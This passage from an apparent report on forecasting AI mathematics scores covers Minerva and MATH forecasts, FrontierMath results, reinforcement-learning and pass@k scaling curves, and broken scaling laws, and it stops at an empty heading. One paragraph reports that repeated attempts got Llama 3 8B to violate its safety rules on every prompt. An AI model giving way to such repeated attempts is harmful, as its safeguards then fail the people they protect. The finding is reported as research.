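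The mathematical data made a far bigger difference. The smallest Minerva beat the largest PaLM, which had about 63 times as many parameters. Hendrycks and colleagues had seen a similar effect on a smaller scale. A GPT-2 model with 0.1 billion parameters scored 5.4% after training on AMPS, while a GPT-3 model with 13 billion, trained on MATH but not AMPS, scored 5.2%. They wrote that training on the exercises helped as much as a 130-fold increase in parameters. Exercises are much easier to add than parameters, so their paper contained evidence that its trend in size was not the best guide to future scores.

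The shares of Minerva's improvement due to size and to data depend on which is counted first. The 8-billion-parameter PaLM scored 1.5% and the 540-billion-parameter Minerva scored 33.6% with a single answer, a difference of 32.1 points. If the increase in size comes first, it accounts for 7.3 points and the data for 24.8. If the data comes first, size accounts for 19.5 points and the data for 12.6. Large models gained more from the mathematical text than small ones did, so adding it also made the scaling curve steeper.

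Minerva's curve seems to flatten between 62 and 540 billion parameters, probably because the largest model had too little training. It saw only 26 billion tokens in its additional training, compared with 109 billion for the 62-billion-parameter model, and Lewkowycz and colleagues describe it as highly undertrained. A forecaster who plotted the three models' scores against parameters alone could have wrongly concluded that larger models had stopped improving.

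Leaked answers do not seem to explain the results. Lewkowycz and colleagues took the 100 problems that the 62-billion-parameter model had solved with the strongest majorities, looked for them in the 250 most similar passages of its web data and found none. They also changed the wording or the numbers in 20 problems it had solved, and accuracy was not clearly higher on the originals. Checking by hand, they estimated that faulty reasoning produced about 8% of right answers overall and 30% on the hardest problems. That lowers the single-answer scores slightly, but far too little to make the forecast correct.

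### When writing out the steps starts to help

Minerva wrote out its steps before answering, an approach that had made results worse in 2021. Hendrycks and colleagues found that accuracy fell from 6.9% to 5.3% when their largest GPT-2 model produced a full solution before its answer. They suspected that an early mistake spoiled the rest of the solution.

The same technique can therefore hurt a weak model and help a strong one. A model that gets each step right 75% of the time will solve a ten-step problem correctly in 5.6% of cases, so it would do better to answer directly if that scores 6.9%. At 90% per step, the rate in the previous section's invented benchmark, it will succeed in 35% of cases. The models of 2021 were evidently too weak to benefit. When Hendrycks and colleagues gave a 0.7-billion-parameter model the entire official solution except the final answer, it still got only about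 40% of the answers right.

This part of the failure combines a bend in the curve with a change of recipe. A forecaster who compared direct answers with written reasoning at 1.5 billion parameters would have chosen direct answers and extrapolated the wrong curve. Caballero and colleagues saw this danger in choosing methods by their results at small scale. How much written reasoning contributed to Minerva's score is uncertain, because the main results include no version of Minerva that answers MATH problems directly.

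Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated the reversal, writing that worked solutions could raise accuracy once models' own text no longer led them into errors. They could not tell from their data how soon that would happen.

### The people who forecast MATH also missed

Jacob Steinhardt, one of the paper's authors, commissioned forecasts of the best MATH score from Hypermind, a site where forecasters compete for prize money. They predicted 12.7% for June 30, 2022, but the result was 50.3%, a level they had not expected until 2025 (Steinhardt, 2023, *AI forecasting two years in*). The forecasters were off by almost 38 points even though, unlike a trend line, they could account for new methods.

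The closing date makes the forecast's error look somewhat larger than it was. Google released Minerva on the day the question closed. The best published score until then was 6.9%, so the 12.7% forecast would have looked slightly too high if the question had closed a day earlier. The best score rose in one large step because a single team combined several improvements and published them together.

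Forecasts for the second year were more accurate. The best score by June 30, 2023 was 69.6%, which Lightman and colleagues reported for a version of GPT-4 with further training on mathematics. That result fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's own forecast, slightly below his median. The crowd forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus was about as accurate as his.

Steinhardt also estimated that about 5 points of the gain came from a larger model, 2 from more training data and 4 from a better balance between the two. He guessed that another 8 came from training GPT-4 on step-by-step solutions that had reached the right answer, and he subtracted 1 because GPT-4 had less specialised mathematical training than Minerva. These are guesses about a model whose details OpenAI had not published, but they suggest that scale mattered more in the second year than in the first. GPT-4 also did not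 need voting. It scored 42.5% with one answer per problem, according to *Improving Large Language Model Fine-tuning for Solving Math Problems* (2023).

Skill at forecasting world events did not transfer very well. In a separate tournament in 2022, superforecasters (people with strong records on other subjects) initially gave only a 5% chance that the best score in 2024 would exceed 55%. Steinhardt attributes this to their failure to foresee Minerva, which appeared close to their deadline. AI experts in the same tournament settled on a median of 80%. Barnett's (2021) Metaculus question, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, closed at the start of 2025 with a best score of 94.8%.

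### Were Hendrycks and colleagues wrong?

In the forecast's defence, $10^{35}$ was a conditional estimate of how many parameters models would need if the log-linear trend held. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* concluded that doing better with practical resources would require "new algorithmic advancements". PaLM's results support the condition, since a general language model with 540 billion parameters and no special mathematical training still solved fewer than one problem in eleven.

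This defence is only partly right, however. The 2021 paper's conclusion calls for "conceptual and algorithmic breakthroughs", but Minerva relied on smaller advances. It used the same kind of transformer and the same next-token training as earlier models. Lewkowycz and colleagues describe their dataset as the main novelty, and they took the voting method and the use of worked examples in the prompt from other recent papers. These were real advances, but a reader of the 2021 paper would have expected a rarer kind that took longer to arrive.

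The figure was also far more precise than the evidence allowed, as the alternative extrapolations show. It is best read as saying that the curve was nearly flat between 0.1 and 1.5 billion parameters, which was true. The paper's broader claim that larger versions of the same models would not soon solve MATH was probably true too. But the estimate was useless for predicting when AI would get good at competition mathematics, because it assumed that researchers would stop improving their methods.

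Developers went on to train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. They also let models reason at much greater length. The effects of these methods have their own scaling curves, which the next section covers.

### From competition problems to open ones

With MATH nearly saturated, attention moved to FrontierMath, a set of original problems that typically take a specialist hours, and sometimes days, to solve. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs it, puts the best score at 2% in late 2024, before OpenAI's reasoning model o3 reached 24%. The best score at the end of 2025 was 40.7%. Todd (2026) gives 94% for September 2026 in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

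Scores on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, rose even faster. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of 48 problems, or 31%, up from the previous record of 19%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 then scored 88%, against about 75% for GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announces a score of 98%, which The Next Web (2026) gives more exactly as 97.6%, consistent with 40 correct answers out of 41.

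Part of the rise from 31% to 88% may have come from a change in the test. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch AI revised the benchmark in June 2026 to address errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. On Tier 4, it corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed 7. A perfect solver could have scored well below 100% on the old version, so a curve that joins old and new scores may bend at the revision even if the models improved steadily. The revision does not affect the later rise to 97.6%.

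OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of its problems, but GPT-5.2 Pro's results suggest that this access does not give the company's models an unfair advantage. The model solved 10 of the 20 Tier 4 problems that Epoch AI had kept from OpenAI, but only 5 of the 28 that OpenAI could see.

At about the same time, school competitions became too easy to test the strongest AI systems well. Several systems earned perfect scores at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), whereas the systems that won gold a year earlier had all failed the last problem. American students qualify for the Olympiad partly through the AIME, so AIME scores no longer distinguish the strongest systems.

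AI has also proved results that no human had. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem that asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. The proof shows that a smooth flow can develop a singularity in finite time when a smooth external force acts on it, and an OpenAI model checked it in the proof language Lean. Aaronson (2026) notes in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that the proof builds on an approach by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. He adds that the case without an external force was still open and that the people involved dispute the credit, and he puts the computing cost at $15 million or more.

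An OpenAI model also resolved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, the argument took 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive a deep known theorem from scratch.

The 2021 curve plotted scores against the number of parameters. These results do not belong on it, because a model that works for days, calls other programs and checks its own proofs differs from GPT-2 in almost every respect, not just size. They do show that a very low score was a poor guide to what would be possible within five years.

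### How forecasters did in 2025 and 2026

Most forecasts have continued to underestimate mathematical progress, with some notable exceptions. In a survey of 421 people, many of them early in AI careers and expecting rapid progress, the median forecast for the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. But the survey's timing helped a great deal. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that before 2025 began, o3 had already beaten the median forecast of those who answered when the record was 2%. Those who answered after o3's result gave much higher forecasts.

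Forecasts made when scores were well above the floor could still fail. In August 2025, Todd forecast 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% by 2030. He was more optimistic than most of his panel, but models passed 32% a year early and had nearly reached 97% by September 2026. One of his explanations is that he had not appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is as large on a logarithmic scale as one from 10% to 20%. This is the power-law assumption from the table of extrapolations above, and it is a better guide than a straight line only while scores are low.

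The misses were largest for open problems. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, which Todd cites, the median date for AI to solve something like a Millennium Prize problem was around 2054. Todd gave a 7% chance that it would happen by the end of 2027. A January 2026 forecast in Planned Obsolescence did better. It gave an 80% chance that AI would solve the hardest Olympiad problem that year and a 20% chance that it would write a paper fit for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science venue. AI had solved the Olympiad problem by August, but whether it had produced such a paper was arguable, because it had found the proofs and perhaps could not yet explain them well enough for a journal.

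Some forecasters expected progress too early. *2025 in AI predictions* records Aidan McLau's forecast of a 60% chance that OpenAI's o-series models, which include o3, would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. A later model solved one in 2026. Simply predicting faster progress would therefore not have corrected every forecast. Forecasters who underestimated progress usually extrapolated from the methods they knew, while the few who overestimated it were often wrong by months instead of decades.

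Forecasters face a position much like that of 2021 with a new benchmark. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, selected 68 difficult problems connected with Erdős that were all open in August 2026. They gave each AI one attempt per problem and a budget of $300, and GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%). By October 29, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 had been solved, many of them in a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. That count includes solutions by anyone, human or AI, at any cost. A forecaster who extrapolated only from the 3% would be predicting what models can do for $300, and could again be badly wrong about how soon the problems will be solved.

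## How does mathematical accuracy grow with fine-tuning data, reinforcement learning and answering time?

Fine-tuning data, reinforcement learning and answering time each have their own scaling curve. Under reinforcement learning, accuracy tends to follow an S-curve, and the first half of a stable training run predicts the second half well. When a model can attempt each problem many times, the average failure rate falls as a power law in the number of attempts, even though the failure rate on any single problem falls much faster. Accuracy also rises when the model reasons for longer, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the compute used, over the short ranges tested. A chart of accuracy against pretraining compute (the compute used for a model's initial training on general text) omits these quantities, so its curve can appear to break when developers start to use one of them.

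### Fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, specialised dataset. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced GSM8K and fine-tuned GPT-3 models with 3 to 175 billion parameters on different amounts of its 7,500 training problems. Accuracy rose with both model size and data. Assuming a log-linear trend in size, they estimated that a model would need $10^{16}$ parameters, about 57,000 times as many as their largest model, to solve 80% of the test problems. Accuracy did not follow a log-linear trend in the amount of data, so they made only a rough guess that the largest model would probably need at least 100 times as many training problems to reach 80%.

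*Broken Neural Scaling Laws* uses these results for its only word-problem fit. It fits the 12-billion-parameter model's accuracy against the number of fine-tuning problems and reports an accurate extrapolation, but it shows the fit only as a chart and doesn't state the number of points or the size of the error. There are probably few points. A series that began at 100 problems and doubled each time would have only seven sizes before it ran out of training data, and a BNSL with one break has six constants to fit. The result shows that the formula is compatible with one model's accuracy on GSM8K, but it is very weak evidence that the formula can forecast word-problem accuracy in general.

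Cobbe and colleagues also found a method whose accuracy grew differently with the amount of training data. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem from a fine-tuned model, labelled each solution by whether its final answer was correct, and trained a second model, the verifier, to predict those labels. At test time, the first model generated 100 solutions and the verifier picked one. The verifier helped a great deal when there were enough training problems but not when there were few, probably because it then learned to recognise particular answers instead of good reasoning. On the full training set, a 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier slightly outperformed the fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model.

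The two curves therefore cross, and a researcher who compared the methods on a small dataset would have picked the wrong one. The estimate of $10^{16}$ parameters has the same weakness as the 2021 forecast for MATH, because it applies only to fine-tuning without a verifier. Cobbe and colleagues made the estimate to show why better methods were needed. Their verifier improved accuracy about as much as a 30-fold increase in model size.

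### Reinforcement learning and its ceiling

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) studying how accuracy grows as a model practises on mathematics problems by reinforcement learning. They fitted

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B},$$

where $C$ is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, $R$ is the average share of correct answers and $R_0$ is its starting value. The ceiling $A$ is the accuracy that the curve approaches as compute grows without end. The midpoint $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of the total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply accuracy rises around it. With $B = 1.7$, a typical value in their experiments, the model has made 24% of the gain at half the midpoint, 76% at twice the midpoint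 and 98% at ten times.

This S-curve, written in terms of the error rate $1 - R$, is M4 with $\alpha = 1$ and therefore a BNSL with a single break at $C_{\text{mid}}$.

In the largest experiment, Khatri and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours and tested it regularly on 1,000 held-out problems. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, leaving out the first 1,500, gave an accuracy ceiling of 64.5%, and the run levelled off near 65%. They also extrapolated from 16,000 GPU-hours to 45,000 for a larger model, Llama-4 Scout, and the curve again closely matched the results. Three repeated runs of a smaller experiment gave ceilings within about 1.5 percentage points of each other, so they treat differences of less than 2 points as noise.

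Early training can thus predict later training, but these forecasts reach only two or three times as far as the data. Forecasts made much earlier would have the problem described for addition, because a curve with a low ceiling and an early midpoint starts out almost the same as one with a high ceiling and a late midpoint. Suppose one run will gain 40 points in total with a midpoint of 10,000 GPU-hours, and another will gain 80 points with a midpoint of about 15,000, both with $B = 1.7$. After 1,000 hours, each has gained about 0.8 points. After 5,000 hours, the gains are 9.4 and 10.7 points. They are clearly different only after 10,000 hours, at 20 and 27 points.

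The ceiling depends on the whole training recipe as well as the model. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61%. Allowing answers of 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed progress at first but led to a higher ceiling, so a researcher who stopped both runs early would prefer the shorter answers. Testing the verifier only on a small dataset would be similarly misleading. Other choices, such as how to order the training problems or average the errors, mostly changed how quickly the model approached its ceiling.

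These forecasts work only for stable recipes, and the S-curve can't be used to predict when a recipe will become unstable, as the researchers' starting recipe did after about 3,500 GPU-hours. The 1,000 held-out test problems also came from the same collection as the training problems, and some runs with small batches (few problems per training step) kept improving on them after their scores on other benchmarks had stopped rising. Forecasting an AIME score therefore requires AIME results, not just the validation curve.

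### Is there always a ceiling?

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, fitted a formula with no ceiling. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems and found that the error rate $L$ on held-out problems followed a power law in compute:

$$\log L = -k(N)\log C + E(N), \qquad k(N) = \frac{K_{\max}}{1 + N_0/N}.$$

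Here $E(N)$ sets the starting level for a model with $N$ parameters and $k(N)$ is the slope. Larger models learned faster, but the slope grew little beyond 32 billion parameters. At first, the 32-billion-parameter model outperformed the 72-billion-parameter one for the same compute, because it could take more training steps. The formula predicted the largest model's slope from fits to smaller models, and results at later training steps from those at early ones. Llama 3 models followed the same formula, though with lower accuracy.

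Tan and colleagues also fixed the total number of training examples and varied how often each problem was repeated. Using each problem up to 25 times made no significant difference, but using each one 100 times caused overfitting. For reinforcement learning, the total number of training examples, counting repeats, seems to matter more than the number of distinct problems, at least when each problem is used no more than 25 times.

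A power law without a ceiling can be accurate over the range of a single study, but it cannot hold indefinitely, because it implies that error eventually falls to zero on any set of problems, including ones with faulty answer keys. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) show how hard it is to tell a curve with a ceiling from one without. They trained Qwen3-14B on 48,000 mathematics problems, fitted both an S-curve and a line in $\log C$ to the first 200 steps, and continued training to step 350, nearly twice the compute. Over the first 200 steps, the two curves were often almost indistinguishable.

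In the later steps, which curve fit better depended on the training data. The run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line. When the researchers added 5,000 coding problems, the model began to level off, and the S-curve fit the MATH and AIME results better. Cheng and colleagues also derive both formulas as local approximations to the same process, in which training shifts a model towards strategies that work. On that account, a close fit over a short range is not evidence for or against a ceiling. Microsoft AI (2026) also describes log-linear gains over many thousands of steps for its model MAI-Thinking-1, on tests including AIME 2025. Such a trend has to end before accuracy reaches 100%, but the straight line doesn't show where.

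The ceiling probably also depends on pretraining. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), the fitted ceilings of ten 20-million-parameter models ranged from 12% to 47%. Models with lower pretraining loss had higher ceilings, and a linear fit to pretraining loss accounted for 90% of the variation. The researchers could not check this for larger models, which would have needed about ten times as much reinforcement learning per run to approach their ceilings.

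All these curves average over many problems, and averages are easier to predict than results on individual problems. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) tried to predict which problems would benefit from reinforcement learning. Some of the gains recurred across independent runs, so they were not due to chance alone, but the signals available before training explained only 30% of this repeatable variation for one base model and 24% for another. Outside mathematics, *EdgeBench* (2026) followed models as they learned from practice on 134 tasks, and S-curves fitted better as the researchers averaged over more tasks. A developer may therefore be able to predict a training run's score fairly well without knowing which problems the model will be able to solve.

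### Many attempts at the same problem

Another way to use more compute is to let a trained model try each problem many times. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ answers is correct. Brown and colleagues (2024) found in *Large Language Monkeys* that the negative logarithm of average pass@k falls as a power law in $k$. When failures are rare, this logarithm nearly equals the average failure rate, so the failure rate also falls as a power law.

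Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, point out that this is puzzling. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, the chance that all $k$ attempts fail is

$$(1-p)^k,$$

which falls exponentially. On logarithmic axes an exponential curve plunges ever more steeply, whereas a power law is straight. They checked 128 MATH problems that models from the Pythia family had attempted, and the failure rate on each problem did fall exponentially.

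The explanation is the mixture of problems. The table gives failure rates for three problems and their average. The last column covers an infinite series of problem types, starting at $p = 0.1$, with each type ten times harder than the one before and half as common.

| Attempts | $p = 0.1$ | $p = 0.01$ | $p = 0.001$ | Average of the three | Average over the endless series |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
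| 1 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% | 96% | 95% |
| 10 | 35% | 90% | 99% | 75% | 65% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 37% | 90% | 42% | 33% |
| 1,000 | almost 0 | 0.004% | 37% | 12% | 16% |
| 10,000 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 0.005% | 0.002% | 8% |

After 100 attempts the easiest problem has almost certainly been solved, and nearly all the remaining failures come from the other two. After 1,000 attempts nearly all come from the hardest. The average failure rate falls slowly because harder problems remain, until all three are almost certain to have been solved. The endless series always has harder problems, and from 10 attempts onward each tenfold increase in attempts halves its average failure rate. This is a power law with an exponent of $\log_{10} 2 \approx 0.30$.

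The general derivation follows the same reasoning. Let $g(p)$ be the density of problems with success rate $p$, and suppose that $g(p) \approx G\,p^{\,b-1}$ when $p$ is small, with $G$ a constant. After many attempts only the problems with small $p$ still matter, and for them $(1-p)^k \approx e^{-kp}$. The average failure rate is then

$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^k\,g(p)\,dp \;\approx\; G\int_0^\infty e^{-kp}\,p^{\,b-1}\,dp \;=\; G\,\Gamma(b)\,k^{-b},$$

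where the last step substitutes $z = kp$, and $\Gamma(b)$ is a number that does not depend on $k$. The exponent $b$ therefore describes the supply of very hard problems. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse under mild conditions: a power law in $k$ requires this kind of distribution. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) had reached a similar result by assuming a particular distribution of failure rates, and *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) gives a short general derivation.

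This explanation also predicts when the power law will fail. If no problem is harder than a certain level, the average failure rate eventually drops much faster, as it does between 1,000 and 10,000 attempts for the three problems in the table. Schaeffer and colleagues describe an example outside mathematics. Repeated attempts to get Llama 3 8B to violate its safety rules succeeded on every prompt, and the failure rate fell faster than any power law. If the model can never solve some problems, the curve instead flattens at their share of the benchmark. Both breaks in the average occur without any change in the model.

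A forecaster can use this by first estimating the distribution of $p$ and then calculating the pass@k curve from it. With $n$ samples per problem, problems with a success rate below about $1/n$ will usually show no successes, but their share still helps estimate the hard end of the distribution. On artificial data with a known exponent, this method had about a tenth of the relative error of fitting a line to the pass@k curve. Line fitting would have required 100 to 10,000 times as many samples to match it. The method still has to assume a shape for the distribution below the smallest rate it can measure, so a cluster of impossible problems could make its forecasts wrong.

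### Finding the right answer among many

Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of the $k$ attempts is correct, but a user also needs to know which one. In formal mathematics, a proof checker can identify it. Word problems need another selection method, such as the majority vote used with Minerva. When Cobbe and colleagues selected answers with a 6-billion-parameter verifier, accuracy rose until about 400 solutions per problem and then began to fall. Pass@k cannot fall as $k$ grows, so the decline must come from the selection step. They suggest that a larger search eventually finds wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.

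Training that makes a model's first attempt more accurate can also reduce the share of problems it solves when given many attempts. In the GSM8K experiments, single-answer accuracy kept rising over many passes through the training data, while the share of problems solved at least once in 100 guesses peaked within the first few passes and then dropped. Cheng and colleagues found a similar pattern with reinforcement learning. Most often, and especially in mathematics, accuracy with one attempt (pass@1) rose and the share of problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts (pass@1024) fell.

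For example, suppose a model's success rates on two problems are 20% and 1%, and training changes them to 60% and 0.01%. Average pass@1 rises from 10.5% to 30%, but average pass@1024 falls from almost 100% to 55%, because the model has nearly lost the ability to solve the second problem. Cheng and colleagues saw signs of such narrowing in the solutions of the model they studied. Over 240 questions from six benchmarks, the average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training.

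However, training does not always cause this narrowing. On BoxNet, a planning task that the original model rarely solved, training on mathematics raised pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Across the six benchmarks, about 13% of the trained model's solutions used a strategy that had not appeared in 16 attempts by the original model. The original model may still have been capable of those strategies, since 16 attempts would usually miss any strategy it used less than about 4% of the time. Either way, a forecast of pass@1 is little help in predicting pass@1024, so each needs its own curve.

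### Longer reasoning

A model can also spend its compute on one long solution instead of many separate ones. *Improving Test-Time Scaling with Adaptive Looped Transformers* (2026) measured accuracy at output limits from 4,000 to 16,000 tokens and fitted

$$\text{accuracy} = u + v\log_2(\text{answering compute}),$$

so that each doubling of compute adds $v$ percentage points. The line accounted for 95.5% of the variation for a standard transformer, and over 99% for two models that reuse their layers several times per token. But the limits span only two doublings, and almost any smooth curve looks fairly straight over so short a range.

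The researchers varied the token limit by cutting off longer responses and scoring what was left. A model that needs 10,000 tokens for a problem will usually fail it at a limit of 8,000, even if it was reasoning correctly, so the resulting curve partly measures how long the model's solutions are rather than how much it gains from thinking longer.

*Test-Time Scaling with Diffusion Language Models via Reward-Guided Stitching* (2026) reports results for Qwen3 on the 30 problems of AIME 2025 that suggest how large this effect can be. In its thinking mode, which writes out long reasoning, the model solved 5 problems with a limit of about 8,000 tokens and 17 with about 16,000. With thinking turned off, it solved 7 within about 4,000 tokens. Thinking therefore did worse than no thinking at the smaller limit and much better at the larger one, most likely because the smaller limit cut off many solutions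 before they reached an answer. The exact figures are uncertain with only 30 problems, but a gain of 12 from doubling the limit is far more than noise, and a straight line through results at smaller limits would have missed it.

Problems that a model has already seen can distort the curve in the other direction. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) found that Anthropic's Sonnet model, set to low effort, answered two AIME 2025 problems correctly in about 10 tokens each, too few for any hidden reasoning. It used 755 and 1,627 tokens on the problems in the same positions in the 2026 exam. The paper treats this as a sign that the model may have memorized the 2025 answers. Memorized answers raise accuracy at the shortest response lengths and make extra reasoning look less valuable than it is.

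These studies do not show where newer models stop benefiting from longer reasoning. AIME could not show this for newer models either, because it no longer distinguishes the strongest ones. A plateau in accuracy is informative only if it occurs well below a perfect score and the limit on reasoning length lets the model finish its solutions.

### When a new quantity looks like a break

Suppose a developer releases four models, each with ten times the pretraining compute of the one before. Pretraining alone adds 5 points each time. From the third model onward, the developer also uses reinforcement learning and longer reasoning.

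| Pretraining compute | Accuracy from pretraining alone | Points added by the new methods | Published accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0 | 10% |
| 10 | 15% | 0 | 15% |
| 100 | 20% | 20 | 40% |
| 1,000 | 25% | 40 | 65% |

When plotted against pretraining compute, the published scores rise by 5 points in the first step and by 25 in each of the next two. The plot has a clear break at the second model, which a BNSL could fit, even though the effect of pretraining has not changed. A forecaster who continues the steeper line would predict 90% for a fifth model, but it will score only 70% if the new methods have reached their ceiling of 40 points.

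Plotting scores against total training compute would not solve the problem. According to Khatri and colleagues, the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, used 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining. Adding that amount moves a model so little along a logarithmic axis that the gain looks like a nearly vertical jump. Training compute also excludes the compute used for answering, so one model can have several scores at the same horizontal position.

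The table also makes the gains look easier to separate than they are, because it assumes that they add up. If better pretraining raises the limit of what reinforcement learning can achieve, as the experiments with 20-million-parameter models suggest, the new method also makes the pretraining curve steeper. The published scores would then reflect a real increase in the benefit of extra pretraining, but only for models that also receive the new training.

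## Do broken scaling laws forecast larger models better than simpler curves?

The evidence is mixed. When Caballero and colleagues tested the BNSL against four older formulas, it gave the best forecast on most tasks. When researchers at Apple later tested it against a newer curve with only two constants, each formula gave the better forecast on half of the benchmarks, and the simpler curve did better on average and on GSM8K. The number and quality of the data points seem to matter at least as much as the choice of formula.

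### The original tests

Caballero and colleagues used a public benchmark of about 90 tasks. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues had released it and argued that scaling laws should be judged by how well they extrapolate. Each task plots performance against the amount of pretraining data. The vision tasks measure the error rate of image classifiers that get only a few labelled examples of each category. The language tasks cover BIG-Bench, language modelling and translation.

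| Formula | Best forecast, vision (72 tasks) | Best forecast, language (20 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | 2.78% | 10% |
| M2 | 4.17% | 5% |
| M3 | 9.72% | 10% |
| M4 | 13.89% | 0% |
| BNSL | 69.44% | 75% |

The BNSL's ability to produce an S-shape does not fully explain this strong result, because M4 can also produce one and the BNSL still beat M4 on 17 of the 20 language tasks.

The size of these wins varied widely, however. On one data-wrangling task, the typical errors of the BNSL and the runner-up were 0.64% and 0.67%, a difference well within the reported uncertainty. On one of the translation models, they were 0.14% and 2.1%. The results also varied by dataset. The BNSL won on 16 of 18 tasks with Birds 200 and 15 of 18 with ImageNet, but on only 8 of 18 with Caltech101, where some of its forecasts missed by about 20% and a plain power law missed by about 13%. Caballero and colleagues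 acknowledge unsatisfactory forecasts in two places, one of which is Caltech101.

None of the language tasks is a mathematics test, and the closest is probably unit conversion. On that task, with one solved example in the prompt, the BNSL was the worst of the five formulas, with a typical error of 1.1% against 0.15% for M3. With two solved examples it was the best, at 0.70% against 0.75%. Because one more example reversed the ranking, these results are weak evidence about which formula suits arithmetic.

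These percentages are relative errors in the error rate, so they are hard to compare with errors in accuracy. If a model gets 98% of problems wrong, a 1% relative error is about one percentage point, or half of the model's accuracy. If a model gets 10% wrong, the same relative error is only a tenth of a point. A small relative error can therefore mean a poor forecast of accuracy when a model solves few problems, which is the hard case in mathematics.

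The fitting procedures also differed. Caballero and colleagues fitted the BNSL themselves but obtained the numbers for M1 to M4 from the team that built the benchmark, so some of the difference in accuracy could come from the procedure instead of the formula. In two further comparisons with M3, with compute on the horizontal axis, the BNSL's advantage was small relative to the uncertainty. Its typical errors were 0.88% and 0.54%, compared with 1.5% and 0.57% for M3.

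### The forecast over a factor of 100,000

Caballero and colleagues also report an accurate forecast at more than 100,000 times the compute of the largest model in the fit. This is much weaker evidence that extrapolation is reliable than it seems.

The forecast is for a single point, GPT-4, on a chart that OpenAI had already published. The chart shows next-token loss, measured in bits per word, on OpenAI's internal code. The number of programming problems the model could solve, which the chart does not show, would have been much harder to predict. The researchers could also see GPT-4's actual loss when they made the fit, and they do not report how well a simpler formula would have done on the same points. The result shows that the BNSL can describe a long, smooth loss curve, but it provides very little evidence about mathematical accuracy.

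### A two-constant curve that is already S-shaped

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, proposed a simpler law for accuracy. If $Q$ is the share of correct answers and $C$ is training compute, then

$$-\log Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}},$$

where $A$ and $\alpha$ are positive constants for each benchmark. They call this a simple power law, which is true of the logarithm of accuracy. Accuracy itself follows an S-curve when compute is on a logarithmic axis, as in this example with $A = 4$ and $\alpha = 0.3$.

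| Compute (arbitrary units) | $-\ln Q$ | Accuracy | Points gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 2% | – |
| 10 | 2.00 | 14% | 12 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 37% | 23 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 60% | 24 |
| 10,000 | 0.25 | 78% | 17 |

The curve starts near the floor, climbs and then flattens as it approaches 100%. To find where it is steepest, write $u = -\ln Q$ and $z = \ln C$. Then

$$\frac{dQ}{dz} = \alpha\,u\,e^{-u},$$

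which is largest at $u = 1$, where $Q = 1/e \approx 37\%$. The two constants set where the climb happens and how fast it is, but they cannot change the shape. Every curve of this kind is steepest at 37%, whatever the benchmark. A BNSL has no such restriction.

The law has the same form as the earlier formula for accuracy under all-or-nothing scoring, with compute in place of parameters. This may explain why it holds, though Krajewski and colleagues present it as an empirical pattern and say they have no mechanism for it. OpenAI had similarly extrapolated the logarithm of GPT-4's pass rate on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

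The simpler law's error curve has a break, just as a one-break BNSL does. The two laws differ in the number of constants to estimate, which is two for the simpler law and six for the BNSL.

Having two parameters makes the curve easier to fit. Taking logarithms again gives $\log(-\log Q) = \log A - \alpha \log C$, a straight line in $\log C$. Ordinary regression finds the best-fitting line exactly, without a grid search over starting values or the risk of the fitting routine getting stuck.

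### The Apple comparison

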